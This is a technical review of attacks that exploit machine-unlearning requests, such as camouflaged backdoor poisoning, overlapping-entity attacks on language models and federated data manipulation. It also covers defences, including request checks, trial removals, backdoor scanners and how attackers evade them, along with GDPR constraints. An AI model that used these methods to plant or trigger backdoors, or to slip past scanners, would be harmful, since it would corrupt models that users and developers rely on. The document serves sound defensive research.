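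The attack works because a language model's internal features for different entities can overlap, even when the entities seem unrelated, so an update that erases one can damage another. To find overlapping entities, the attacker asks the model the same questions about each one and records the features at every layer. The attacker then whitens the features, much as SPECTRE does, and compares their directions. Two entities count as overlapping if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. Finally, the attacker requests the removal of entities that overlap with the target.

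A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, these requests lowered the target's score by 0.331 and unrelated entities' scores by 0.082. Requests to unlearn the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the target's score by only 0.052. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of demographic groups, where gradient ascent reduced the score from 0.850 to 0.281.

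The attacker doesn't have to plant data but does need access to the features of the model or a closely related one. When Li and colleagues chose the entities with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the target's score fell by 0.090 to 0.168. The attacker in the main tests could also choose from 100,000 removable entities and request the removal of several for each target. An attacker would have far fewer entities to choose from if the provider accepted such requests only from the people or companies concerned.

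### Requests that waste computation

The attack in *Hard to Forget* (2021) increases the computation needed for unlearning rather than changing the model's answers. It targets certified methods, which guarantee a result close to what retraining would give. These methods make a quick approximate update for each request and track how much error may have built up. When the total reaches a limit, the developer has to retrain from scratch. According to Di and colleagues' summary, the attacker adds carefully chosen noise to some training records so that removing them forces retraining far more often than usual.

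For example, suppose removing an ordinary record uses up 1% of the allowed error and removing a poisoned one uses up 25%. A hundred requests to remove ordinary records would then force one retraining, while a hundred requests to remove poisoned records would force 25. The attacker must get the poisoned records into the training data and keep the right to withdraw them.

SISA has a similar weakness that an attacker can exploit without poisoned data. If an attacker contributes 20 ordinary records to a system with 20 shards and the developer assigns them at random, the records will fall into about 13 different shards on average. If the attacker then withdraws all 20, the developer must retrain about 13 of the 20 models. Handling requests in batches reduces the computation that both attacks cause, but people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

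### From image benchmarks to deployed systems

The table compares what the main attacks on a model's behaviour require. Amounts of planted data are relative to the clean training data unless given as a number of records.

| Attack | Planted data | Knowledge of the model | Result if the developer retrains from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images (Huang and colleagues) | None | Parameters, results of trial removals, or a similar model | Fails |
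| Camouflage for one target (Di and colleagues) | 0.6% poison, 0.6% camouflage on CIFAR-10 | Gradients from a similarly trained model | Works |
| BAU, single image | 5 poison, 10 to 15 camouflage records | None | Works |
| ReVeil | 1% to 10% poison, five times as much camouflage | None | Should work |
| Correctly labelled backdoor (Zhao and colleagues) | 1% poison, 3% camouflage | A surrogate model | Works with SISA |
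| UNCLEAN | About 5% poison | A surrogate model | Not tested |
| Overlapping entities (Li and colleagues) | None | Internal features of the model or a relative | Not tested |

All but the last of these attacks have been tested only on image classifiers, most of them trained on small images. It is uncertain how much planted data a camouflage attack on a large language model would need. If the number of documents were all that mattered, as with the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, ReVeil's ratio of five to one would mean about 1,250 camouflage documents for 250 poisoned ones. But no experiment described here has tested that, and camouflage for text might need a very different ratio.

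The attacker also needs a developer who changes the model in response to requests. Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low in 2024 because unlearning was not yet widely used. Retraining a large language model for every request would be too expensive, so a provider would probably wait for the next full training run or use an approximate method. If the provider waited, the attacker would lose control over the timing, but the backdoor would still appear in the next version.

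An approximate unlearning method would respond sooner but might leave traces of the camouflage, as such methods left traces of poison in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. That may be why UBA-Inf reached 89% with SISA and only 54% with gradient ascent. The attack by Zhao and colleagues worked well with both, so a developer can't rely on incomplete unlearning for protection.

The attack is also harder to carry out on a training stream, where the poison and the camouflage could arrive in different batches. In the camouflage experiments, the developer trained on both together, over many passes through a fixed dataset. If the poison came first in a stream, the backdoor might work until enough camouflage arrived, giving the developer a chance to detect it. If the camouflage came first, later training might weaken its effect before the attacker was ready. An attacker could send both at a steady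 rate, but the balance would then depend on how much of each got through the developer's filters.

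## Checking an unlearning request before carrying it out

An attacker who asks a developer to unlearn altered or invented records relies on nobody noticing that the model never trained on them. In their survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) say that developers can often detect such requests easily by comparing them with the training data, for instance by using hashes.

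A strict hash comparison catches altered files, because changing even one pixel gives a file a different hash from the stored record. But it also rejects honest requests from people whose copy has changed. Saving a photograph as a JPEG can discard detail even at the highest quality setting, so someone who kept only a re-saved copy of their own picture would fail the check.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested six looser comparisons, which accept a file if it is close enough to a stored record. Four used perceptual hashes, codes that change only a little when an image changes a little. The fifth compared the features a neural network extracted from the images, and the sixth measured the distance between their pixel values. The honest requests were CIFAR-10 images re-saved as JPEGs at several quality settings, and the malicious ones were images altered to damage the model.

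Most of the comparisons had an AUROC above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely. When the attacker kept the alterations small, which weakened the attack only slightly, the AUROC often fell well below 0.5 because the malicious files were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. The neural-network comparison, which had been highly effective against unrestrained attackers, became the worst of the six.

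If re-saving an image moves it a distance of 3 from the original and the attacker changes it by at most 2, any threshold that accepts honest users' re-saved copies also accepts the attack. The developer could instead flag files that are suspiciously close to the original without being identical, but the attacker could respond with slightly larger changes.

A loose comparison is still useful against crude attacks. In one attack, the attacker started with ten images of random pixels and adjusted them using the results of trial removals. The resulting images lowered accuracy on the retained data by 67 points. Huang and colleagues expect their comparisons to catch most requests of this kind.

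### Removing the stored copy instead

Huang and colleagues also propose a stronger procedure. The developer searches the training data for the closest match to the submitted file and unlearns the stored copy instead, so the attacker's alterations never reach the unlearning method. In their linear model, the developer would subtract yx, which training added, instead of y(x + δ).

The developer has to keep all the training data in searchable form. A search returns a closest match even for a picture that was never in the data, so the developer still needs to limit the distance allowed between the submitted file and its match. That limit can be loose, because accepting an altered file no longer lets the attacker choose the direction of the update. The main risk is that the file may match someone else's record.

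This procedure can't stop an attacker who requests the removal of genuine records chosen to damage the model. The ten images whose removal by gradient ascent raised the error from the usual 3.8% to 30.9% were all genuine. An attacker who had contributed 100 images could choose from about 17 trillion sets of ten, but would still have to work out which sets do harm, presumably by testing them on a similar model.

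Gradient ascent was most sensitive to the choice of images when the request was small. A developer could therefore combine small requests into larger batches, although an attacker with enough records could fill a whole batch. With exact unlearning, larger requests were slightly riskier because they leave less data to train on.

### Who has the right to ask

A developer can record which account supplied each record and accept removal requests only from that account. An attacker then can't have other people's records removed, which leaves fewer sets of records whose removal would do harm. But an attacker who planted camouflage records did supply them, so a request to remove them passes this check.

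Account records also don't always identify who has the legal right to erasure. The GDPR gives this right to the person the data is about, who may not have supplied it. A woman whose former employer uploaded her photograph can ask for its removal, and so can someone whose name a crawler collected from a web page. In these cases the developer has to check the requester's identity against the content of the record.

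Ownership is harder to check if the developer never sees the data. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals or banks train a shared model without handing over their records. Quan and Montana (2026), in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, analyse a system in which each client converts its records into features and sends the server only sums computed from them. The server adds up the clients' sums in two matrices, S and G, and calculates the classifier W as

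W = (S + γI)⁻¹ G

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small constant. To remove a record, a client sends the record's contribution and the server subtracts it. The result is identical to retraining, but only if the contribution was really part of that client's data. A server that doesn't check will subtract whatever it receives.

Quan and Montana show that a malicious client could use such a server to undo another client's deletion. The malicious client submits changes that alter the hidden sums by known amounts, observes how the classifier changes after each one, and solves for the sums. If it does this before and after the other client's deletion, the difference between the two results is the deleted contribution, which it can then send back to the server.

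With 512 features and ten classes, the client needs at least 52 responses from the server before the deletion and at least 52 after it, and no other client may change the model while it collects them. When the server published its classifiers at high precision, the attack recovered the label of every deleted MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested.

Ownership checks would stop both the invented changes and the unauthorised return of deleted data, but a client could still learn about the hidden sums by adding genuine records of its own. To prevent that, the server has to reveal less, for example by publishing the classifier less often or adding noise to it.

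### Scoring genuine records for suspicion

Camouflage records pass checks of both membership and ownership, so a detector needs some other sign. Zhang and colleagues look at how confident the model is about each record. In BAU, their own attack, poison and camouflage images resemble each other but have different labels, so the model has trouble learning either. Their first detector measures its uncertainty with the Gini impurity:

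impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

Here p₁ to p_C are the probabilities the model assigns to the C classes. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the impurity is about 0.04. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, it is about 0.54. The developer flags a record if its impurity is above a threshold. The check takes one run of the model per record and no retraining.

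The second detector is for SISA, where each record is used to train only one of several models. It calculates the standard deviation of the probabilities that the models give to the record's correct label. Five models that have all learned to recognize deer might give an ordinary deer photograph 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.94, a standard deviation of 0.03. For a camouflage image, the model that trained on it might give 0.95 while the others, affected by the poison, give 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.21.

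The table gives the AUROC of both detectors against BAU's single-image and trigger versions, before the developer has removed any camouflage.

| Images | Single-image attack: impurity, one model | Trigger attack: impurity, one model | Trigger attack: impurity, five shards | Trigger attack: spread, five shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 |
| Clothing | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
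| Traffic signs | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 |

Splitting the data into five shards lowered the impurity detector's AUROC against the trigger attack by about 0.14 on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each model then has less clean data but nearly as many camouflage images, so it fits the camouflage better. The spread detector did better with five shards, but its AUROC fell to between 0.698 and 0.829 with nine shards. Models trained on so little data also disagree more about clean images.

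The impurity detector usually improved as the attack went on. On the digits, its AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.962 after 80% of the camouflage was removed, so a developer who missed the first requests might catch later ones. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 0.958 and then fell to 0.806. It may have fallen because the backdoor had begun to work, since impurity is also low when a model is confidently wrong about an image. A score based on the probability of the correct label would distinguish these confident errors from confident correct predictions.

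Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and camouflage images. This ratio doesn't affect the AUROC, but it strongly affects what share of flagged requests are malicious. The clean images were also a random sample, whereas people who ask for erasure may have unusual records for which the model's predictions are less confident. Real requests could therefore cause more false alarms than the clean images did.

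Zhang and colleagues' tests covered only BAU, in which the poison has wrong labels, so they don't show that either detector would work against two other attacks. In the attack that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026, every planted record has its correct label, so the model may be confident about all of them. Requests in the UNCLEAN attack contain only ordinary images, which should also get low scores.

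### Unusual gradients

Liu and colleagues also describe a defence that Qian and colleagues proposed in 2023, which compares each record's gradient with those of other records in its class. If the gradient is too different, the developer leaves that record out of the removal and carries out the rest of the request. One way to measure the difference is the cosine similarity:

s(z) = g(z) · ḡ / (‖g(z)‖ ‖ḡ‖)

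where g(z) is the record's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient for its class. A value near 1 means that removing the record would change the model in much the same way as removing a typical member of the class.

This may be more useful against some kinds of camouflage than others. Zhao and colleagues designed their camouflage's gradients to oppose the trigger's effect, which might make them unusual for their class. Di and colleagues designed theirs to imitate training on one genuine image with its correct label, so the gradients may look normal. The developer would also keep an honest requester's record if it was unusual.

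In federated learning, the server can't inspect clients' records, but it can measure the updates they send. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack and a defence in this setting. In the paper's example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants a competitor's customer to get a low rating. It finds the records in its own data that most support the customer's high rating and alters their features to resemble the customer's. It then sends an unlearning update based on the altered records, which makes the model forget more about the customer than it should.

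When two malicious clients each asked to unlearn 0.3% of their records, the attack succeeded on average against 55% of targets in a set of real credit records and 80% to 93% in four other datasets. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but the malicious clients sent larger updates than the others in the first rounds of training. The defence therefore multiplies unusually large updates by a fraction such as 0.1. Multiplying by 0.1 reduced the attack success rate to 35% on shopping records, 15% on handwritten digits and 58% on CIFAR-10.

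Shrinking an update is gentler than refusing a request, but it leaves some of an honest client's data in the model. Chen and colleagues treat any update above the upper quartile as malicious. Taken literally, that rule would flag a quarter of all updates even if every client were honest, and they don't report a false positive rate. An attacker could also alter records less, which might produce smaller updates that are harder to spot. They did not test the defence against such attacks, but without it, malicious clients who altered their records only 60% as much still succeeded against 60% to 90% of targets in the three datasets tested.

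### The cost of refusing lawful requests

Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 80% of the malicious requests and 15% of the lawful ones. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.91, close to the best result in the table for the trigger attack. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 requests.

| | Malicious | Lawful |
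|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 14,985 |
| Let through | 20 | 84,915 |

A developer who refused every flagged request would turn away about 187 lawful ones for each attack caught. Each wrongful refusal could deny someone a legal right, which discarding a clean training record at intake would not do.

As adopted in 2016, Article 12 of the GDPR gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, with up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. The organisation can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. It may refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it must demonstrate that they are. A flag from this detector would be poor evidence, since 99.5% of flagged requests are lawful. The organisation must also give its reasons for a refusal and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court. Detailed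 reasons could help an attacker evade the detector next time.

Under Article 17, the right to erasure applies when, for example, the data is no longer needed or the person withdraws the consent its use was based on. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and some research, but not protecting a model from attack. The right covers only personal data, so it wouldn't oblige a developer to unlearn photographs of trucks. An attacker could get around this by making camouflage from photographs of themselves.

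It is less clear whether erasure has to extend to the trained model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that this depends on the model. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If a model meets that standard, the developer can delete the stored record without changing the model, and a malicious request has no effect until the next training run.

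Given these rules, treating a flag as a reason to investigate makes more sense. A month is also enough time to combine requests into batches. But reviewing the 15,065 flagged requests at ten minutes each would take about 2,500 hours.

The developer could also remove more than the requester asked for. If the poison and camouflage came from the same account, unlearning everything from that account would remove both. The developer loses little by doing this if the requester is honest, but the method fails if the attacker planted the poison from a different account.

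### Requests that contain no data

The developer can also avoid user-supplied records. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who want a language model to forget them provide only a name, plus a short description if the name is ambiguous. The researchers point out that submitting the text to be forgotten exposes it a second time, and that the provider would find such submissions hard to audit. They also cite work in which attackers link common, harmless words to the material to be forgotten, so that unlearning it makes the model worse in general.

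Their method, MAGE, uses the model's own answers to build the forget set:

1. It asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the people, works and other entities in each answer. It keeps those that appear in at least two or three of the ten answers, depending on the test.
2. It asks about each of these in connection with the person, which brings up further entities, and links them all in a network.
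3. It follows the links at random, favouring the strongest, and has the model turn each into a question whose answer is the person. For Taylor Swift, one question asks which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014.
4. It writes similar questions about related people, whom the model should still remember.

An ordinary unlearning method then trains the model on these questions. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with eight famous people. They scored how much of the correct answers the model could still give, from 0 to 1. With the unlearning method that caused the most forgetting, the score for the targets fell from 0.678 to 0.330. With a forget set based on Wikipedia, the score was 0.369.

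The score for related knowledge also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404. That unlearning method did not use the questions about related people. With a method that did, the model retained more of both kinds of knowledge, scoring 0.486 on the targets and 0.584 on related knowledge.

MAGE needed an average of 88 rounds of questions, or up to about 880 queries, for each famous person. It relies on what the model outputs when questioned, so it may work less well for lesser-known people. In a test with a fictional author, it recovered the birthplace, an award and some book titles, but missed the parents' occupations. The forget set might therefore omit private information that the model outputs only in response to an unusual prompt.

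A requester who supplies only a name can't submit altered records, and the provider can compare the name with an identity document. Camouflage attacks would also be harder, because the attacker couldn't select individual documents for removal. The attacker might get around this by writing all the camouflage about one invented person and asking the provider to remove that person from the model.

Li and colleagues did not test MAGE against malicious requests. It might well be vulnerable to the attack on overlapping entities that Li, Zhu and colleagues tested, because unlearning with MAGE's questions also weakened the model's knowledge of related people. That attack needs only the names of things to forget, so the provider would have to check that each requester is entitled to have the name forgotten. Even a lawful request could damage what the model knows about someone else.

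## Checking the model after unlearning, and what a full defence would need

An unlearning request can damage the model even when the records it lists are genuine and belong to the requester. The developer can see some of the effects of any request by carrying it out on a copy of the model first.

### Trying the removal on a copy

A trial removal has four steps:

1. The developer carries out the request on a copy of the current model, or retrains a new one if they use exact unlearning.
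2. They compare the result with the current model on a trusted reference set.
3. They scan it for backdoors.
4. They release it if it passes both tests, and otherwise hold it and investigate.

No experiment described here tested the whole procedure, but before-and-after measurements from the attack experiments suggest that step 2 would easily catch the altered images in Huang and colleagues' attack, which ruin the model's accuracy. It would also catch their most damaging set of ten genuine images, which would pass a check of the request. Attackers who search for harmful requests by trial and error would also learn less, because the public model doesn't change until a request passes.

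The developer also needs to know how much damage an honest request does. When Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 250 random images from an unpoisoned model, accuracy fell by 7 points, compared with 10 points for their camouflage images. A limit on accuracy loss strict enough to stop the attack might therefore block many honest requests.

A developer can set the limit by running trial removals on random sets of the same size. Past requests would make a better baseline, once the developer has enough of them, because people don't choose their requests at random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) simulates people who ask because the model confidently classifies their data correctly, and others who ask because an attack suggests that the model trained on their record.

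Exact unlearning does little harm to accuracy, which leaves step 2 with almost nothing to detect. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAU, single image | 87.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| BAU, trigger | 86.8% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, with SISA | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.0% |

The trusted set contains neither the target image nor the trigger, so the model stays about as accurate on it as before. In one of Di and colleagues' tests on a linear classifier, average accuracy was 81.63% with clean data and 81.65% after the removal, but the final model misclassified the target every time.

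Comparing individual predictions doesn't solve this problem if the developer retrains. Separately trained models disagree on hundreds of CIFAR-10 test images without any attack, so one more disagreement would not stand out, even if the target were in the test set.

For a language model, the trusted set has to cover the subjects an attack might damage. Li and colleagues' attack on overlapping entities mostly damages the model's knowledge of one target. Questions about that target would reveal the damage, but the provider doesn't know which target the attacker chose. The provider could use the attacker's calculation to find entities whose internal features overlap with those in the request, then test the model's knowledge of those entities.

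### Scanning after every request

A backdoor scanner looks for a planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested two scanners on models poisoned with BAU, with all the camouflage still in place. For each class, the first scanner, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. An unusually small change is suspicious. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index with an alarm level of 2, and the poisoned models averaged 1.06. The second scanner shuffles parts of the network and measures how the network's features change. Its AUROC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

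Zhang and colleagues argue that these scanners should work once the camouflage is removed, because BAU then becomes an ordinary backdoor attack. They did not run the scanners at that stage. They also point out that the developer would have to repeat the scan after every unlearning request, which takes a lot of computation.

For example, scanning a model trained on 43 kinds of traffic sign takes 43 searches. Each search starts from a random pattern, so Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times on each model, which would take 215 searches here. Repeating this after each of 100 requests would take 21,500 searches, compared with 215 for checking the model once after all 100. Batching may also make the backdoor easier to find, because BAU's trigger rarely works until most of the camouflage is gone.

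Zhao and colleagues tested two defences after their backdoor had become active, and neither worked well. STRIP overlays an input with clean images and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes, since a strong trigger tends to dominate the mixture. On CIFAR-10, inputs with and without the trigger had overlapping scores. On ImageNet-10, the model's answers to triggered inputs changed more than they would if the trigger dominated. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are rarely active on clean images, stopped the attack only when it removed so much that accuracy fell substantially.

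The wider record of scanners is mixed. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop methods for finding backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the developer has other models for reference.
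- Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it requires much more computation.

A developer who has already run trial removals on random sets of records could use the resulting models as the reference for weight analysis, because they differ from the model under test mainly in which records are missing.

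Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, and a scanner may flag them in a model that nobody has poisoned. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

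Newer scanners avoid searching through every possible input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research on a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It has the model generate text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention patterns.

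According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 20%. A provider that scanned after every request would need a much more precise estimate, because even a 5% rate would delay a lawful removal in one of every 20 scans of clean models.

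The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title and would not have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a scanner that examines only the parameters of a fine-tuned model and identifies one token of the trigger phrase. It needs no data and never runs the model, so it would suit frequent scans. Attackers who knew how it worked reduced its success to 0 of 16 models by not training the layers it examines and filling them with other values. An attacker who can only submit data and unlearning requests couldn't do that. This scanner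 and Microsoft's would still need testing on backdoors that unlearning has activated.

### The poison is still in the data

The developer can also look for the poison itself. Let D be the clean data, P the poison and C the camouflage. By the definition of exact unlearning,

train on D ∪ P ∪ C, then unlearn C = train on D ∪ P

where both sides stand for the same distribution of models. The camouflage attack therefore ends as an ordinary poisoning attack. Good behaviour before the removal says nothing about the new model, but the poison has been in storage all along and is still there. Any detector that can find P in D ∪ P has another chance to do so. The developer should therefore rerun data detectors on what remains before releasing the new model.

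Checking the model before the removal can't replace checking it afterwards, because the camouflage changes what some detectors measure. Suppose a model can't tell BAU's 20 noisy copies of an image apart. With five copies labelled wrongly and 15 correctly, it learns to give the wrong label a probability of 0.25. The loss on each poisoned copy is then −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, which a loss filter might flag. After the removal, all the remaining copies have the wrong label, so the model fits them and their loss falls towards zero. In contrast, the model's response to the trigger is weak until the camouflage is gone, so detectors that look for this response have less to find before the removal. It therefore makes sense to run loss filters on the model from before the removal and feature-based detectors on the model from after it.

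The developer can also use the unlearning request to narrow the search for poisoned data. In BAU's single-image attack, searching the stored images for close matches to the forget set would find the five poisoned copies, which have a different label.

Clean-label poison is harder to find. Di and colleagues report that their poison and camouflage have similar feature distributions, and conclude that filters based on those distributions would not remove them. Their attack also worked after some planted records were deleted at random, so a partial clean-up might not be enough. They say that a defence others published in 2022 against the technique they used to build the poison might work against the camouflaged version. The equivalence argument implies that the problem is no harder than ordinary clean-label poisoning, which is already hard to detect.

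### When the equivalence breaks down

Approximate unlearning doesn't guarantee the same result as training on the remaining data. Zhao and colleagues' control tests on CIFAR-10, which used gradient ascent for every removal, show that the difference can be large.

| Training data | Images removed | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Random clean images | 3.9% | 7.3% |
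| With poison | Random clean images | 60.7% | 83.6% |
| With poison and camouflage | Unaltered originals of the camouflage | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| With poison and camouflage | Camouflage | 12.7% | 87.9% |

The attack success rate in the last row reached 87.9%, although the developer removed only a sixth of the camouflage. If gradient ascent only undid the camouflage, the rate should be at most about 61%, the rate with poison alone. Gradient ascent also strengthened the backdoor when the removed images were random and clean. A detector that examines only the stored data can't measure this extra harm, so the developer has to test the model they will release. The 89.0% with SISA also exceeds 61%, and remains unexplained.

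The developer could check how closely an approximate method matches retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides such checks into behavioural ones, which use the model's answers, and parametric ones, which use its parameters or quantities derived from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that answers alone can't establish how close the match is, because for any model it is possible to build another that gives identical answers but keeps all the original model's information in a hidden layer.

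Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each hidden layer of an unlearned model with the same layer in several models retrained without the deleted data. They used 14 methods to make a network forget the handwritten digit 3, and almost all of them reduced its accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. Yet none of the approximate methods matched the retrained models on every internal test. The comparison required five retrained models, which takes more computation than carrying out the request by retraining once. Passing it also wouldn't show that the model is safe, because successful unlearning activates a camouflage attack.

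Exact methods also work only under certain conditions. Some fail if the requester chooses what to remove after studying the published model, because that model can reveal random choices that the method reuses. In the federated system that Quan and Montana analyse, a server that didn't check for duplicates could subtract the same record twice.

### Requests that contain nothing suspicious

Arazzi and colleagues say in their introduction that they believe no defence can fully prevent an attack whose unlearning request contains only unaltered data, but they do not prove this. It is easier to support the narrower claim in Li and colleagues' paper on MAGE that auditing the forget set alone may not be enough. However, Arazzi and colleagues' own attack, UNCLEAN, poisons about 5% of the training data, so a developer could look for that poison before training and again after an unlearning request.

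Arazzi and colleagues tested three defences designed for the training phase. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after unlearning was 92.7% without a defence, 87.7% with Neural Cleanse, 88.6% with a method that filters suspicious images, and 59.4% with I-BAU, which trains the model not to depend on small changes to its input. Neural Cleanse never flagged the attacker's class as suspicious. The researchers attribute this to the trigger appearing with two labels during training, which prevents a strong link to either. Unlearning breaks one of those links, so a scan afterwards might do better, but they did not report one.

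They also tested only approximate unlearning. Zhao and colleagues have since run a version of UNCLEAN with SISA, removing only records from the training data, and the attack success rate rose from 15.8% to 76.7%. Such a large effect from retraining without a few hundred ordinary images is surprising, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, retraining doesn't stop UNCLEAN, and finding the poison is even more important.

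The claim is strongest for attacks that plant no poisoned data, such as Li and colleagues' attack on overlapping entities, where the harm comes from carrying out a valid request properly. A search of the stored data would find nothing, so the provider has to rely on a trial removal and test the resulting model with questions about the right subjects.

### Too many removals to test in advance

Testing every possible removal in advance would be impractical for a developer. A contributor with only 20 records can ask to remove any combination of them, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, counting the empty one. BAU's single-image attack uses 20 records on three of the four image sets, and the attacker removes the 15 that act as camouflage. Even a developer who knew that 15 records would be removed would have 15,504 subsets to test.

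Schoepf and colleagues took 141 seconds to retrain a model on CIFAR-10. At that speed, testing the subsets of 15 would take 25 days, and testing all the subsets would take more than four and a half years. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' exact method for simple models takes about 20 milliseconds for some removals, which would cut the time for all the subsets to about six hours. But a contributor with 40 records has about a trillion subsets, and testing them would take nearly 700 years even at that speed. Each test would also have to detect a change in the model's answer to one unknown image.

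Three cheaper rules are possible, and an attacker with several accounts can weaken all of them.

A defender can test the removal of each contributor's whole data, which takes one trial per contributor. This could expose an attacker who keeps the poison in one account and the camouflage in another, because removing the camouflage account's data would activate the backdoor. But the attacker could divide the camouflage among ten accounts. In Zhang and colleagues' trigger attack on CIFAR-10, removing a tenth of the camouflage raised the attack success rate only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Testing pairs of accounts would not help much, and would take 499,500 trials for 1,000 contributors.

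**The developer adds up small requests over time**, treating all of a person's requests as one and comparing the latest model with a fixed earlier version, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) tests the same principle for privacy. It studies certificates that limit how much a model reveals about whether it ever trained on someone's data. Its experiment split one user's removal into several requests and certified each separately. Each request met its limit, but the removal as a whole exceeded it. The measured leakage was 0.36 with two requests, 0.56 with four and 0.91 with eight, the last of which is 3.1 times the certified level. The AUROC of an attack that guesses whether the model trained on the user's data rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

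An attacker who used several accounts would start a new total with each one. The developer could instead add up everyone's removals and run a full check after every 1,000. That check would cover all the attacker's accounts, but it would also include the effects of hundreds of honest requests, which would make the attack's effect harder to see.

One defence is to remove everything a requester supplied, even if they ask to remove only part of it. Each contributor then has only one possible removal, which can be tested in advance. If the poison and camouflage came from the same account, they are removed together. However, an attacker who puts 20 records in 20 separate accounts can still choose any of the 1,048,576 combinations of records to remove. The rule also prevents people from having one photograph removed while keeping the others in the training data.

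All three rules would work better if the developer could tell which accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks or payment details could help, but the developer would have to collect more personal data from people who are asking to have their data removed.

### What a full defence would need

The table lists the parts that such a defence would need and the evidence for each.

| Requirement | Purpose | Evidence |
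|---|---|---|
| Records that link submissions to later requests | Reject invented data and requests from the wrong person | Huang and colleagues tested file matching, which missed small alterations. The benefit of ownership checks is inferred. |
| The remaining training data, or a substitute | Retrain, and rerun poison detectors | Retraining is tested. Stored sums can replace it for simple models. Rerunning detectors after a removal is inferred. |
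| Trial removal | Find harm before release | Accuracy before and after removal is tested. The full procedure is inferred. |
| Cumulative accounts | Catch attacks split into small requests | Tested for privacy, inferred for poisoning. |
| A trusted reference set | Measure the change in behaviour | The attack experiments used clean test data in this way. It misses unknown targets and triggers. |
| A route for disputed refusals | Correct false alarms | Inferred from the error rates of detectors and the legal right to complain. |

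The substitute in the second row comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In their models, only the final steps learn from the data, and those steps depend on it mainly through sums. Subtracting a person's share from the sums and rechecking a few choices matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests tested. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49% with features designed entirely by hand and 98% with features from a large pretrained network, but the method can't remove anything from that network. The sums also can't replace the records in a search for poison.

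Several of these requirements conflict with the purpose of unlearning. Investigating a request means keeping the disputed records for a while, and they may be the best clue to where the poison is. A developer could search for related records during the month that the GDPR normally allows for a response, then delete the disputed ones and keep only their hashes. The developer could use the hashes to recognise a repeated request, but not to run a new detector or reconsider a refusal.

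Keeping the old model for comparison also creates a privacy risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify the deleted records in a set of candidates. The attack did no better than chance with only the new model, but with both models its AUROC was 0.953 when 250 records had been deleted together and 0.9998 when only one had. The developer should therefore keep the old model private and delete it soon after the check.

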